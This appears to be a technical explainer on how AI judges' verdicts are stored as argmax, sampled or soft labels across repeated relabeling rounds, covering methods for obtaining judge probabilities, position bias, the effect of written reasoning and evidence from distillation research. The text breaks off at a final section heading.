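# Argmax, sampled and soft labels from AI judges over repeated relabeling rounds

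## AI judges, their three kinds of label, and relabeling rounds

An AI judge is a language model that developers use to label, score or compare items. For example, it may decide whether a chatbot's answer is safe, or which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The judge's verdicts are the options it can choose from for an item. Some developers use the verdicts only to measure another model. Many also use them to train a reward model (a model that scores answers while a chatbot learns by trial and error) or a new judge, which may then label the training data for its own successor.

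When AI judges relabel items over repeated rounds, a developer has to decide how to record each verdict. If a judge leans 70 to 30 toward one verdict, the developer can store that verdict, a verdict picked at random with those odds, or the odds themselves. The choice hardly matters when the judge is nearly certain, but when a second verdict has real support, it determines whether the next judge gets any sign of that support.

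### From raw scores to a judgment distribution

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Suppose the prompt shows the judge an item and asks for one of two words, "acceptable" or "harmful". In the simplest setup only the logits of those two words matter, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

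$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of verdict $i$, the sum runs over all the verdicts the judge may give, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wrote the function this way in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, where they described "distillation", their name for training a small model on the probabilities of a large one. The function gives each verdict a probability, and these probabilities, which add up to 1, are the judgment distribution for the item.

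If the logits are 2.00 for "acceptable" and 1.15 for "harmful", a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 70% and 30%. These depend only on the gap of 0.85 between the logits, so adding the same number to both changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap and makes the split roughly 85 to 15, while a temperature of 2 halves the gap and makes it about 60 to 40. A temperature below 1 therefore sharpens the distribution, moving probability from the less likely verdicts to the most likely one, and a temperature above 1 flattens it. The most likely verdict is the same at every positive temperature, and its probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

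### One item, three labels

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to come off a prescribed antidepressant, and the chatbot describes a gradual reduction in dose and recommends talking to a doctor first. Informed people could disagree about whether that answer is acceptable or harmful. An AI judge gives it 70% "acceptable" and 30% "harmful".

Items like this aren't unusual. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared safety ratings from several AI judges. In one category, Haiku differed from the other judges by marking most responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated domains. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a safety judge with a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or is disputed.

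The argmax of a function is the input at which the function is largest, so an argmax label is the verdict with the highest probability. For the antidepressant item, that verdict is "acceptable", which the developer stores as (1, 0), as if it were certain. A judge that gives "acceptable" a probability of 51% produces the same argmax label as one that gives it 99%.

For a sampled label, the developer draws one verdict at random from the judgment distribution. At a temperature of 1, the draw is "acceptable" seven times in ten and "harmful" three times in ten. The record again holds one verdict, (1, 0) or (0, 1). Any description of a sampled label should include the temperature, because at 0.5 the same judge returns "harmful" only about 15% of the time, and at 0 it always returns the argmax. A developer who asks a judge for a one-word answer at an ordinary chat setting and saves the reply is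 collecting sampled labels.

A soft label is the judge's whole probability distribution over verdicts, such as (0.7, 0.3), and the next model is trained to match those probabilities. Argmax and sampled labels are both hard labels, since each is a single verdict.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, make nearly the same distinction between "discrete" judges, which return one verdict, and "probabilistic" judges, which return the distribution. They argue that training a judge on single verdicts, such as the majority label, necessarily erases minority viewpoints. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, make a similar argument about human votes and criticize the older practice of treating disagreement between annotators as noise around a single right answer. They argue that on an item with a 60–40 split, a model that reports 60% confidence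 is better than one that reports 100%, even if the overconfident model scores higher on a test that counts only majority answers.

AI judges add a complication that neither position settles. A model computed the 30%, rather than someone polling ten doctors, so it may reflect a real division among informed people or the judge's confusion about the item. A soft label preserves it in either case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that AI labels replace the probability that a human would prefer one answer with a proxy probability, so much depends on how closely the two match.

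### Why developers train on AI labels

Developers use AI judges mainly because human annotators are expensive, and good annotation gets harder to buy as tasks get more complex. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes learning preferences from language models as "standard practice" but notes that querying a large judge for every score during a training run is also slow and expensive. Developers therefore have the large judge label a dataset in advance and train a small reward model on the result. According to the paper, most such pipelines keep only a binary label for each pair of answers. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) replaces the large judge with programs that do the labeling at roughly a fiftieth of the price of labels from GPT-4.

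Researchers also have reasons other than cost for using AI labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted supervision that could keep up with more capable models, and a way to change a model's objective without collecting new human labels each time. They had a language model choose the less harmful of two responses using written principles, then trained a preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons together with human labels for helpfulness. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On summarization, people preferred the AI-trained model to a baseline 71% of the time and the human-trained one 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. Both teams trained on soft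 labels, though Lee and colleagues rounded theirs, turning (0.6, 0.4) into (1, 0), when counting how often the AI labeler agreed with people.

Li and colleagues recently trained judges on another model's verdicts. The teacher, which supplied the labels, was Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, and the students were two much smaller models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The team sampled the teacher's votes at a temperature of 1.0, with a randomly chosen persona for each vote. They used half of the budget to collect ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts and averaged them into soft labels, so seven votes out of ten for an answer became a label of 0.7. They used the other half to collect one sampled label on each of 50,000 prompts.

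Other current work sits at the argmax end. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b score answers from 0 to 9 at a temperature of 0, trained smaller judges on about 164,000 examples built from those scores, and used the smaller judges to reward chatbots in training. (Strictly, a temperature of 0 picks the likeliest token at each step, so the score is the likeliest one given the reasoning that the model wrote first.)

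### A relabeling round

A relabeling round puts these pieces into a loop:

1. The current judge, acting as teacher, computes a judgment distribution for every item in a pool.
2. The developer turns each distribution into an argmax, sampled or soft label.
3. The developer trains a new judge, the student, on the items and their labels.
4. The student takes over as teacher and labels the same pool again, or a new one.

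The three kinds of label differ only at step 2, but everything the student learns from the teacher passes through that step. On the antidepressant item, an argmax label gives "acceptable" a probability of 1. A student that fitted the label perfectly would put no probability on "harmful" when it became the labeler. Real students don't fit perfectly, and they also learn from neighboring items, so calculation and experiment are needed to find how quickly the 30% shrinks over many rounds.

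Few developers run the loop in exactly this form, but several run something close to it. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) samples up to a fixed number of judgments per example from the current judge, keeps an example only if one of the judgments is correct, trains the next judge on the kept examples, and repeats. For Qwen3Guard, several existing Qwen models first voted on the safety of each item. The team then split the data in half, trained a strict and a loose judge on each half, and had them relabel the other half, marking an item "controversial" where they disagreed. The team cleaned up the labels with another exchange between the halves, using a larger Qwen model as teacher. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also describes using the finished judge to supply rewards for training a chatbot.

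In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran eight iterations in which language models labeled pairs of answers, a reward model learned from the labels, and its mistakes on human-checked pairs guided the choice of what to label next. When they scaled up to tens of millions of pairs, they used the reward model more directly. One filter kept a pair's existing preference label if the reward model gave that label a probability above 0.5, and otherwise sent the pair back to the language models. This is effectively an argmax rule, because it treats a pair at 0.51 the same as a pair at 0.99.

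### Two things "minority" can mean

On the antidepressant item, "harmful" is a minority judgment because it has real support, but less than the leading verdict. People also use "minority" for a verdict that is rare across a dataset. For example, a collection of chatbot answers may contain very few harmful ones, all so plainly harmful that no judge hesitates. "Harmful" is then rare in the dataset, even though the judges don't disagree on any item.

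Argmax labels can lose "harmful" verdicts when the judge is uncertain about individual items. If 100 of 1,000 items are certainly harmful and the other 900 are certainly acceptable, argmax labels correctly record 100 "harmful" verdicts. But if the judge gives each of the 1,000 items 90% "acceptable" and 10% "harmful", argmax labels record no "harmful" verdicts, even though the average share of "harmful" is still 10%.

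*MultiSoc-4D* (2026) uses the word in the dataset sense. It found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all relied on fallback labels when annotating Bengali social media posts, and avoided the rarer, more specific ones. "Other" made up about 51.8% of the category labels and "Neutral" 65.3% of the sentiment labels. The two senses can overlap here. If a specific label is a close second on many posts, storing only the top label for each post will make it look rare, and a developer who reads only the totals may conclude that the posts contain little of it.

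### Ten items at 70 to 30

Suppose the judge rates ten items like the antidepressant one, each at 70% "acceptable" and 30% "harmful", and the developer totals the stored labels.

| Label | Stored for one item | "Acceptable" over ten items | "Harmful" over ten items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argmax | (1, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| Sampled, temperature 1 | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | about 7 | about 3 |
| Soft | (0.7, 0.3) | 7.0 | 3.0 |

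The split is only "about" seven to three because sampling is random. The chance of getting exactly seven "acceptable" labels and three "harmful" ones is 27%. The chance of getting six to eight "acceptable" labels is about 70%, and in about 3% of cases all ten are "acceptable", so the sampled labels match the argmax labels. The share varies less with more items. Over 1,000 items, the number of "harmful" labels will usually fall within 30 of the expected 300.

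Statisticians who estimate how common a category is also distinguish between these two methods. *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (2023) uses the standard names, "Classify and Count" for tallying a classifier's single answers and "Probabilistic Classify and Count" for adding up its probabilities, and warns that both lean toward the mix of categories in the classifier's training data. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) reviews the evidence on which is better. One study of text found that averaging probabilities beat even corrected counts when the labels were annotators' judgments from the text alone, provided that the probabilities were calibrated (verdicts given a 30% probability were right about 30% of the time). Other researchers found that averages are also biased when the true mix shifts. The 7.0 and 3.0 in the table are therefore exact totals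 of what the judge computed, but how well they estimate anything else depends on how good the judge is.

Sampling one label per item roughly preserves the share of "harmful" labels in the group but loses the judge's division on each item. The antidepressant answer goes into the dataset as simply acceptable or harmful, and someone reading the ten sampled labels can't tell whether the judge was split on all ten items or confidently labeled seven acceptable and three harmful. Drawing several labels per item and keeping them all, as Li and colleagues did with ten votes per prompt, recovers the division. Ten votes are still a coarse measure, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points on a 70–30 item, and their average is already a noisy soft label.

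## Obtaining a judge's probabilities

The 70–30 split on the antidepressant answer came from two logits that the developer could look up. In practice, the service that runs the model may not return logits, or the prompt may have the judge write out its reasoning first, after which the logits put nearly all the probability on one verdict. To get a judge's probabilities, a developer can read them from the verdict tokens, ask for a verdict many times and count the answers, or ask the judge to state a probability. These methods differ in cost and can give quite different numbers for the same item.

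### Reading the verdict tokens

To read the verdict tokens, the developer ends the prompt where the judge must give its verdict and looks up the probability of each possible next token. With an open-weight model, the developer can also force the opening words of the reply, such as "Verdict:". Some probability always goes to tokens that aren't verdicts, so the developer divides each verdict's probability by the total for all the verdicts. If "acceptable" has 0.63 and "harmful" has 0.27, the split is again 70 to 30. This method can only distinguish verdicts that start with different tokens.

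Reading the judge's first-token probabilities is the cheapest method because it takes one call with a one-token reply. The result has no sampling noise. The method requires a service that returns token probabilities, and it fails when the judge begins its reply with something other than the verdict. A law article, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), cites a 2024 study by Xinpeng Wang and colleagues that found mismatch rates above 60% between first-token probabilities and the answers that models then wrote.

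In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how much accuracy developers lose by ignoring these probabilities. Their judges were GPT-4o and three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each judge scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, scored two answers together, and named the better of two, with and without written reasoning. The test items were pairs of answers with a known human preference, from four categories of the RewardBench benchmark and from MT-Bench. The mean (the average of the options, weighted by their probabilities) was more accurate than the mode (the argmax) in 92 of 120 comparisons.

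When GPT-4o scored answers singly and without written reasoning, the mode of its score distribution picked the better answer on RewardBench 84.0% of the time, and the mean did so 88.0% of the time. Most of the difference comes from ties. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, while the other has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 4. The modes tie at 7, but the means are 7.4 and 5.8. GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of pairs, which earned half credit. The mean was right on 72% of those pairs, which raised overall accuracy by nearly 4 percentage points.

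These accuracy figures come from pairs with a clear winner (for MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human judges were unanimous), so they are weak evidence about contested items. On all 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons, including contested ones, using the mean reduced GPT-4o's squared error from 0.145 to 0.097, measured against the average of the human votes on a scale from 0 to 1.

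Long scales cause a different problem. When GPT-4o scored from 1 to 99 after writing out its reasoning, it gave an average probability of 0.036 to each multiple of 5 and only 0.002 to each adjacent number. The bumps in such a distribution reflect a tendency to use round numbers, so it is wrong to interpret each bump as a separate body of opinion.

### Asking many times

A developer who can't see token probabilities can run the same prompt repeatedly at a temperature of 1 and count the verdicts. This works with any service, and it still works when the judge reasons first. The price is one full reply per vote, and the precision improves slowly. With $N$ votes on a verdict of probability $p$, the standard error is

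$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

When a judge's probabilities for two verdicts are 70% and 30%, estimating them with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 84 sampled votes. If a verdict has a probability of 10%, it will not appear at all in about 35% of ten-vote samples.

Counting also assumes that the judge's answers vary when the judge is uncertain. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found cases where the answers barely vary. They told models how many of ten coin tosses had come up heads and asked for a prediction for 100 tosses, at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o-mini behaved as if it scaled up the observed share, so that seven heads became 70. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B gave varied answers to the same question, and every model gave varied answers when asked how long a person of a given age would live. A judge that gives ten identical votes may therefore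 be working out a single answer to this sort of question, and might not put 100% on that answer if asked for a probability.

### Asking for a number

The developer can instead ask the judge to write down the probability that the answer is harmful. This takes one call, works with any service, and lets the judge reason first. But the written number may not match how often the judge would label the answer harmful, or how often people would.

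In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B state a probability for each category of a text, with reasoning turned off, and compared the results with human annotators' votes. They used two datasets, one of news sentences labeled as factual or opinionated and one of online comments labeled as hate speech or not. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the stated probabilities were closer to the human votes than the argmax of the same reply. For Claude Sonnet 5 on the news sentences, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of the distance between two distributions) from the human votes was 0.130 for the stated probabilities and 0.259 for the argmax. The smallest reduction was for Luna on the comments, from 0.293 with the argmax to 0.268 with the stated probabilities.

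Several companies now sell access to these probabilities. OpenAI's Decisions API, for example, takes a yes/no or multiple-choice question and returns a probability for each answer. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 such systems in *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently*. For some questions, the correct probability was known exactly, such as 0.6 for drawing a red token from a bag where 12 of 20 are red. They checked whether each returned probability fell on the correct side of various thresholds, because a program that acts on a threshold would otherwise make the wrong decision.

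OpenAI's model, gpt-6-luna, was on the wrong side 0.1% of the time with yes/no questions and 16.5% of the time with multiple-choice questions. A system that ignored the text and gave every option the same probability would have been wrong 13.9% of the time. Three of the 13 systems did worse than that with both kinds of question. Another system, d1-ultra, was more accurate on the bags with yes/no questions in one run, but with multiple-choice questions in a run about 11 days later under the same model name.

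Each returned probability looks normal, so a developer can't spot these failures by reading the output. A partial check, which needs no labeled data, is to ask about each option separately and see whether the probabilities add up to 1. When Zhou and colleagues asked gpt-6-luna about each of four colors as a choice between two statements, the sum differed from 1 by 1.76 on average, which implies an average error of at least 0.44 per color. Wrong probabilities can also add up to 1, so passing this check doesn't show that the probabilities are right.

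### How close the methods come

Li and colleagues compared the methods on the same 1,000 test prompts. For each prompt, they took the share of ten votes that went to one of two answers, and measured the mean squared error (MSE) between that share and the judge's probability. The votes in the first column below came after written reasoning, and "stated" means that the judge wrote a number.

| How the probability was obtained | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
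| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated, no reasoning | 0.1255 | 0.1823 |
| Stated, after reasoning | 0.1065 | 0.1571 |
| Ten votes | 0.1248 | 0.1916 |
| Thirty votes | 0.1217 | 0.1840 |
| Token probabilities | 0.1162 | 0.1775 |
| Token probabilities, temperature scaled | 0.0839 | 0.1173 |
| Stated, after training with a Brier reward | 0.0764 | 0.0893 |

Extra votes reduced the error very little. If the difference in error between ten and thirty votes on Gemma is all sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, then an unlimited number of votes would still leave an error of about 0.120. Most of the error is in the judge's probabilities themselves, so estimating them more precisely doesn't remove it.

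Temperature scaling did help, and it takes almost no extra work once some items with known vote shares are available. The developer finds the single temperature that best fits the judge's probabilities to those items, then uses it for all the others. Gemma's agreement with the majority stayed at 80.7%, so the whole improvement came from making the probabilities less extreme. Zhou and colleagues similarly found, with current systems and human votes, that a temperature fitted on labeled examples reduced the error of multiple-choice probabilities for all 13 systems.

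The result in the last row required training the judge. Li and colleagues used their 50,000 single votes and rewarded the judge with $1-(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the probability it wrote and $y$ is a single vote, 0 or 1. If the true share of votes equal to 1 is $q$, the average reward is $1-(p-q)^2-q(1-q)$, which is highest when $p=q$. The judge therefore learns to report the share even though it is trained only on single votes. Ordinary supervised training on the ten-vote averages, which used as much of the budget, reached only 0.0972 on Gemma.

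An MSE of 0.0764 is still a typical error of about 28 percentage points, some of it due to noise in the ten-vote targets. More importantly, those votes came from Gemini with its personas rather than from people, so the table shows how well a small judge can match a larger model's imitation of a varied population. Li and colleagues also tested the trained judges on human data, and the Gemma judge agreed with the majority of three experts 73% of the time. However, agreement with a majority doesn't show whether the judge gets the size of the minority right.

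### Averaging the two presentation orders

When a judge compares two answers, the order in which it reads them often affects its verdict, an effect called position bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave four judges pairs of equal-length news summaries in both orders and made them choose one from each pair. Swapping the order reversed the preference on 24% of pairs for gpt-oss-120b and on as many as 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

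The direction of the bias is hard to predict. GPT-4o-mini mostly favored the second summary in *BayesJudge* (2026), but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Zarei and colleagues traced much of the bias to the layout of the prompt. Judges favored the summary next to the article in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout. A correction for one prompt can therefore worsen the bias in another.

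The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, which doubles the number of calls. The result can then depend on whether the developer combines the two judgments before or after picking a winner. Suppose a judge would give answer A 70% with no order effect, a logit gap of 0.85, and that coming first adds 2 to an answer's logit. With A first, the gap becomes 2.85 and the judge gives A 95%. With A second, the gap is −1.15 and A gets 24%. Picking a winner for each order gives one win to A and one to B, which is a tie, while averaging the probabilities gives A 59%. In this simple model, the average always favors the answer the judge would prefer with no order effect, because the boost shifts the logit gap by the same amount in each direction.

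Wang and colleagues tested whether to average a judge's probabilities across the two response orders before picking a winner, or to pick a winner in each order and then combine them. The judges could answer "A", "B" or "tie". With written reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench was 73.1% when the probabilities were averaged first and 56.7% when the winners were picked first. GPT-4o gained far less from averaging first, going from 88.1% to 88.4% with reasoning and from 89.3% to 90.3% without. It is also better to keep the average as a probability, since Llama's squared error was 0.222 using the mean of its averaged distribution and 0.265 when that distribution was turned into an outright verdict.

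Averaging the probabilities doesn't restore the original 70%, though. In the example, it moved the split to 59–41. Averaging the logits would give exactly 70%, but only if position adds a fixed amount to the logit, and one extreme value can dominate the result. For example, 99.9% and 20% average to 94% as logits but to 60% as probabilities. A judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first will average to 50–50 on every pair, and its soft labels will look like deep disagreement. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly warns that averaging over orders reduces the variation without correcting the model's preferences.

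On pairs where the order changes the verdict, an average near 50% may still be about right. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' verdicts matched the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs where the order made no difference but on only 47–51% of the others, so the judges were guessing on those. People don't necessarily disagree on the items where a judge guesses, however, so a developer should store both readings along with the average. Readings of 95% and 24% have nearly the same average as two readings of 59%, but they describe a different situation.

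Newer models may need this averaging less. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with a thinking mode showed almost no position bias on multiple-choice questions and on questions about several documents. Results from judging tasks are less reassuring. The 24% for gpt-oss-120b came from a judge that reasons. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether models could tell original machine-learning research from a version with a planted flaw, and found that Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position effects. For judges that assess one item at a time, the order in which the prompt lists the verdicts can also matter, and the same averaging applies.

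### What reasoning does to the distribution

Many developers have the judge write out its reasoning before the verdict. This can improve the verdict, but it pushes the token probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that they are no longer useful as a measure of uncertainty. When GPT-4o named the better of two answers on RewardBench, Wang and colleagues found an average standard deviation of 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it, on a scale where the two verdicts are 0 and 1. An item with a 70–30 split between the verdicts has a standard deviation of 0.46. If every other item were certain, an average of 0.065 would correspond to about one 70–30 item in seven, and 0.002 to about one in 230.

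The cause is what the developer is measuring. A judge's overall probability for a verdict $v$ is an average over all the lines of reasoning $r$ it might write:

$$P(v)=\sum_r P(r)\,P(v\mid r)$$

The token probability of a verdict $v$ after one piece of reasoning $r$ is only $P(v\mid r)$, which leaves out the judge's uncertainty about which reasoning to write. Once the judge has written that the answer "gives safe and standard advice", the verdict is almost certain to be "acceptable", even if other reasoning it could have written would have led to a different verdict.

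When the probabilities read after the judge's reasoning are close to 0 or 1, all three labels come out nearly the same. If the reading is 99.9% "acceptable", the argmax label is (1, 0), the sampled label is (1, 0) in 999 cases out of 1,000, and the soft label is (0.999, 0.001). The soft label is then effectively a hard label, even if the developer stores probabilities to four decimal places. Which kind of hard label it resembles depends on how the judge produced the reasoning. With reasoning sampled at a temperature of 1, three runs in ten might end nearly certain of "harmful" and the rest nearly certain of "acceptable", so the soft label is effectively a sampled one. With reasoning written at a temperature of 0, it is close to an argmax label.

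In *Constitutional AI*, soft labels worked much better than hard ones when the model judged without reasoning. When it judged with reasoning, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues noted that proper soft labels would require several pieces of reasoning per item. They instead clamped the probabilities, which takes less computation, by moving any value outside a fixed range to the nearest edge of that range. Clamping to 20–80% improved the results slightly and clamping to 40–60% improved them further, so they used 40–60% for their main results. Without clamping, the chatbots learned to give more extreme responses.

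Clamping makes the labels less confident but can't recover the lost distribution. It turns a reading of 99.9% into 60%, whether the item was contested or had an obvious answer. Nearly all the readings were at the extremes, so nearly all the labels became 60–40 one way or the other, giving the losing verdict 40% even on items where nobody would defend it.

The simplest way to keep the distribution is to leave out the reasoning, which doesn't reduce accuracy for many judges. When Wang and colleagues had judges give scores and used the mean, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. On RewardBench, GPT-4o was also more accurate at choosing between two answers without reasoning (90.5%) than with it (88.6%). Small judges that must name a winner are the exception. Without reasoning, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. For such a judge, a stated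 probability is worth trying, since the judge can then reason before giving a number instead of a verdict. In Li and colleagues' table, reasoning reduced the error of stated probabilities for both models.

Wang and colleagues' judges are now old, and the collapse varied among them. Llama-3.1-8B's standard deviation on the same task fell only from 0.318 to 0.215. Evidence on recent reasoning models is less direct. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five frontier models on 100 moral scenarios with thinking off and on. Thinking brought the models' verdicts closer together on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed, but created new splits on about 5% of the other scenarios. These results measure agreement between models rather than the spread within one, but they matter to a developer who hopes to get a distribution by polling several reasoning judges.

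### Asking a judge to randomize

One piece of reasoning gives one verdict, so the developer can run the judge many times and let the verdicts vary. Alternatively, the developer might tell the judge to answer "harmful" 30% of the time if it thinks 30% of informed people would, but current models are very bad at following such an instruction.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, in a fresh call each time. When they asked for "1" 49% of the time, they almost always got "0". All eight models behaved this way, switching suddenly to "1" near 50%, and raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to the maximum of 2 made essentially no difference. In another test, models had to assign an ambiguous piece of genetic data to gene A or gene B in proportion to earlier counts. Five models correctly reasoned that they should answer "A"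 40% of the time, but then nearly always answered "B".

A reasoning judge may well do the same with opinions. If it concludes that informed people are split 60 to 40 and then has to give one verdict, it will probably choose the larger side on every run. Ten runs would then produce ten votes for the majority and none for the minority, even though the judge's reasoning included the minority each time. Anyone who counts votes from a reasoning judge should read some of the reasoning to check for this.

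Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found the same weakness in newer models. They told models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one of the same two servers 99.7% of the time. Neither changing the temperature nor turning off thinking fixed the problem. Qwen3 got worse with thinking off, answering 42 every time it was asked for a random number from 1 to 100. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may be part of the cause. When asked for a random digit, OLMo3-7B-Think put 69% of its probability on "3", while the raw model it was built from gave no digit more than 14%.

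A developer can still use sampled labels, but the draw has to happen outside the model. The developer obtains the judgment distribution by one of the methods above, then picks the verdict with an ordinary random number generator. When the distribution comes from token probabilities and the judge gives its verdict without reasoning first, sampling the verdict token at a temperature of 1 does the same thing.

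### Fallback labels and unused ones

A judge can only put probability on the verdicts that the prompt offers, and the instructions affect how it divides that probability. In *MultiSoc-4D*, the prompt told the four annotating models to answer "No" to the hate speech and sarcasm questions whenever they were unsure. The models marked 1.85% of comments as hateful, against 9.2% in a human-calibrated reference, and missed 79% of the hateful comments and 75% of the sarcastic ones. (The paper elsewhere lists human calibration as future work, so these percentages are rough.) The instruction applied before anyone chose how to store the labels, so a comment that seemed 40% likely to be hateful was supposed to get a "No" however many samples were drawn.

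Judges may not use a label for conflicting evidence even when they are offered one. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four judges fact-checking claims and let them answer "conflicting" when the evidence pointed both ways. The prompt described this label in detail, gave three examples of it and forbade the judges to pick a side on those claims. They still answered "supports" or "refutes" on 21% to 48% of the claims that the dataset marked as conflicting. In one case, a panel of three judges saw evidence for and against the claim that face masks cause hypoxia and answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

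Xu then asked the judges, in a new conversation, whether the evidence for each claim was two-sided. The two judges that passed the study's validity checks answered yes for about two thirds of the conflicting claims on which they had picked a side. A developer who wants to find contested items may therefore benefit from asking that question separately, which requires one more call per item.

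## What the smaller probabilities carry

On the antidepressant item, the soft label differs from the argmax label only by the 30% it puts on "harmful". Researchers studied how such probabilities affect a student model long before they used chatbots as judges, in distillation work on photographs, handwritten digits and speech. The student could learn from the teacher's probabilities alone or from the correct labels as well.

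Distillation was originally meant to save computing. A very large network, or the average of several networks, can be accurate but too slow to serve many users. Rich Caruana and collaborators had already shown that a single small model could learn much of what such a group had learned. Hinton and colleagues wanted to know what made this work, and pointed to the probabilities of the options the large model didn't rank first. A photograph of a BMW has only a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot, and a student model that copies both probabilities learns something about how cars, trucks and carrots relate. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, give the example of an image that a teacher model rates 72% cat, 20% fox, 6% dog and 2% rabbit. The argmax label is "cat", and it would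 still be "cat" if the fox and rabbit probabilities were swapped.

Soft labels from a judge with two verdicts can rank the answers it judges. An answer at 30% "harmful" is closer to the boundary between the verdicts than one at 2%, and the student can learn which features of an answer go with the difference. If the judge has three verdicts, or gives scores from 0 to 9, its soft labels also rank the losing options for each answer, which is impossible with two verdicts because only one loses.

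Very small probabilities barely affect the student's training loss. For example, one handwritten 2 might have a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. Hinton and colleagues therefore raised the temperature, which makes these probabilities larger. At a temperature of 20, the "3" gets half the probability of the "2", and the "7" gets about a third. They trained the student at the same high temperature and then ran it at 1. A contested item doesn't need this, since a probability of 30% is already large enough to affect the loss.

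### The student that never saw a 3

Hinton and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74 errors.

They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 test images of a 3, so it recognized about 87% of a digit it had never seen. Most of the errors had a simple cause. A network adds a fixed number, called a bias, to the logit of each option, and the student had learned a bias for "3" that was much too low. Raising it by 3.5 cut the total to 109 errors, with only 14 on 3s, which means that the student got 98.6% of them right. (The researchers chose 3.5 because it gave the best result on the test images, so the last figure is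 a little flattering.)

The student can only have learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. This is the most direct evidence that a student can learn about an option from soft labels even when that option is never the most probable. If "harmful" came second on every item in a pool, the student could still learn from the soft labels which answers are closer to harmful. Sampled labels would also include a verdict that the judge gives a 30% probability, but almost never one that it gives a one-in-a-million probability. The student's low bias for "3" suggests that a student that never sees a verdict ranked first may underuse it even after learning to recognize it. A developer needs some items with known labels to find the right correction.

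Distillation also helps in a way unrelated to resemblance. Fang and colleagues review evidence that soft labels act as a regularizer, meaning they discourage the student from fitting its training data too confidently. Label smoothing, which gives every losing option the same small probability, has a similar effect. But smoothing can't explain the missing 3, since it would give "3" the same probability on every image. The clamped labels in *Constitutional AI* were close to smoothed ones in this respect.

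In a second experiment, Hinton and colleagues used a speech model with 85 million parameters, similar to the one in Android voice search. It assigned each short slice of audio to one of 14,000 categories. The figures below are for the same model.

| Training data | Labels | Accuracy on test audio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All (about 700 million examples) | Hard | 58.9% |
| 3% (about 20 million examples) | Hard | 44.5% |
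| 3% (about 20 million examples) | Soft | 57.0% |

With hard labels, the student severely overfit the small dataset, and the team had to stop training early to reach even 44.5% accuracy. Soft labels made early stopping unnecessary, and the student recovered 87% of the accuracy lost by discarding the other data.

The experiment compares a good teacher's probabilities with true labels from the original transcripts, whereas the developer of an AI judge has to choose between a teacher's probabilities and the same teacher's top verdict. The teacher had trained on the full dataset, so its probabilities let the student benefit indirectly from the 97% of the data that the student never saw. Argmax labels from the same teacher would also have passed on some of what it had learned, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the smaller probabilities.

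### Why a soft label is a steadier target

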